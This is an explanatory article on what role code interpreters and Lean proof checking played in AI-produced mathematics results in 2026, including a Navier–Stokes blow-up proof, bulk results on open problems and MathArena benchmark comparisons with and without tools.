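AI labs have disclosed little about what code contributed to the largest results. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents, and work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI doesn't say what the agents ran code for, or whether any group worked without it.

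Code could not have settled the question by itself. A simulation can show a vortex spinning faster and faster, but it can only compute finite speeds over finitely many steps. The proof constructs a vortex in which very large terms cancel so exactly that the outside force on the fluid stays smooth, and it uses analysis to show that the speed becomes infinite. Programs might have helped the agents test candidate vortices, but this is a guess.

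The proof checker's role is much clearer. After the agents finished the argument, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean and verifying it. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also used Lean to verify their proof that the Euler equations, a frictionless version of Navier–Stokes, can break down in the same way. According to Scientific American, they had used Anthropic's models to work through the mathematical possibilities. It is unclear from that description whether the models ran any programs.

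In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples (21%) among these results. The counterexamples are the results most likely to have relied heavily on a program's search, although some are infinite objects that no program can list. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders have no record of how the model worked on the other 362.

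*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models 68 of Erdős's conjectures. In the main run, GPT-6 Astra disproved one by counterexample and proved another, and the other four models resolved none.

Nobody has published a comparison of any of these research systems with and without an interpreter. The closest evidence comes from MathArena and concerns final answers. Since August 2026, MathArena has given models Python and the algebra system SageMath, without internet access. To save money on a side experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues ran four models without tools on three sets of 65 research questions drawn from September papers. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 89.2% and 93.1%, against 91.5% with tools on the regular September questions. Opus scored between 70.8% and 83.9% without tools, against 82.1% with them. For Sol at least, the interpreter seems to have made little difference. But the questions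 differed, and nobody had reviewed those in the side experiment, so the comparison could easily hide a gain of several points from the interpreter.
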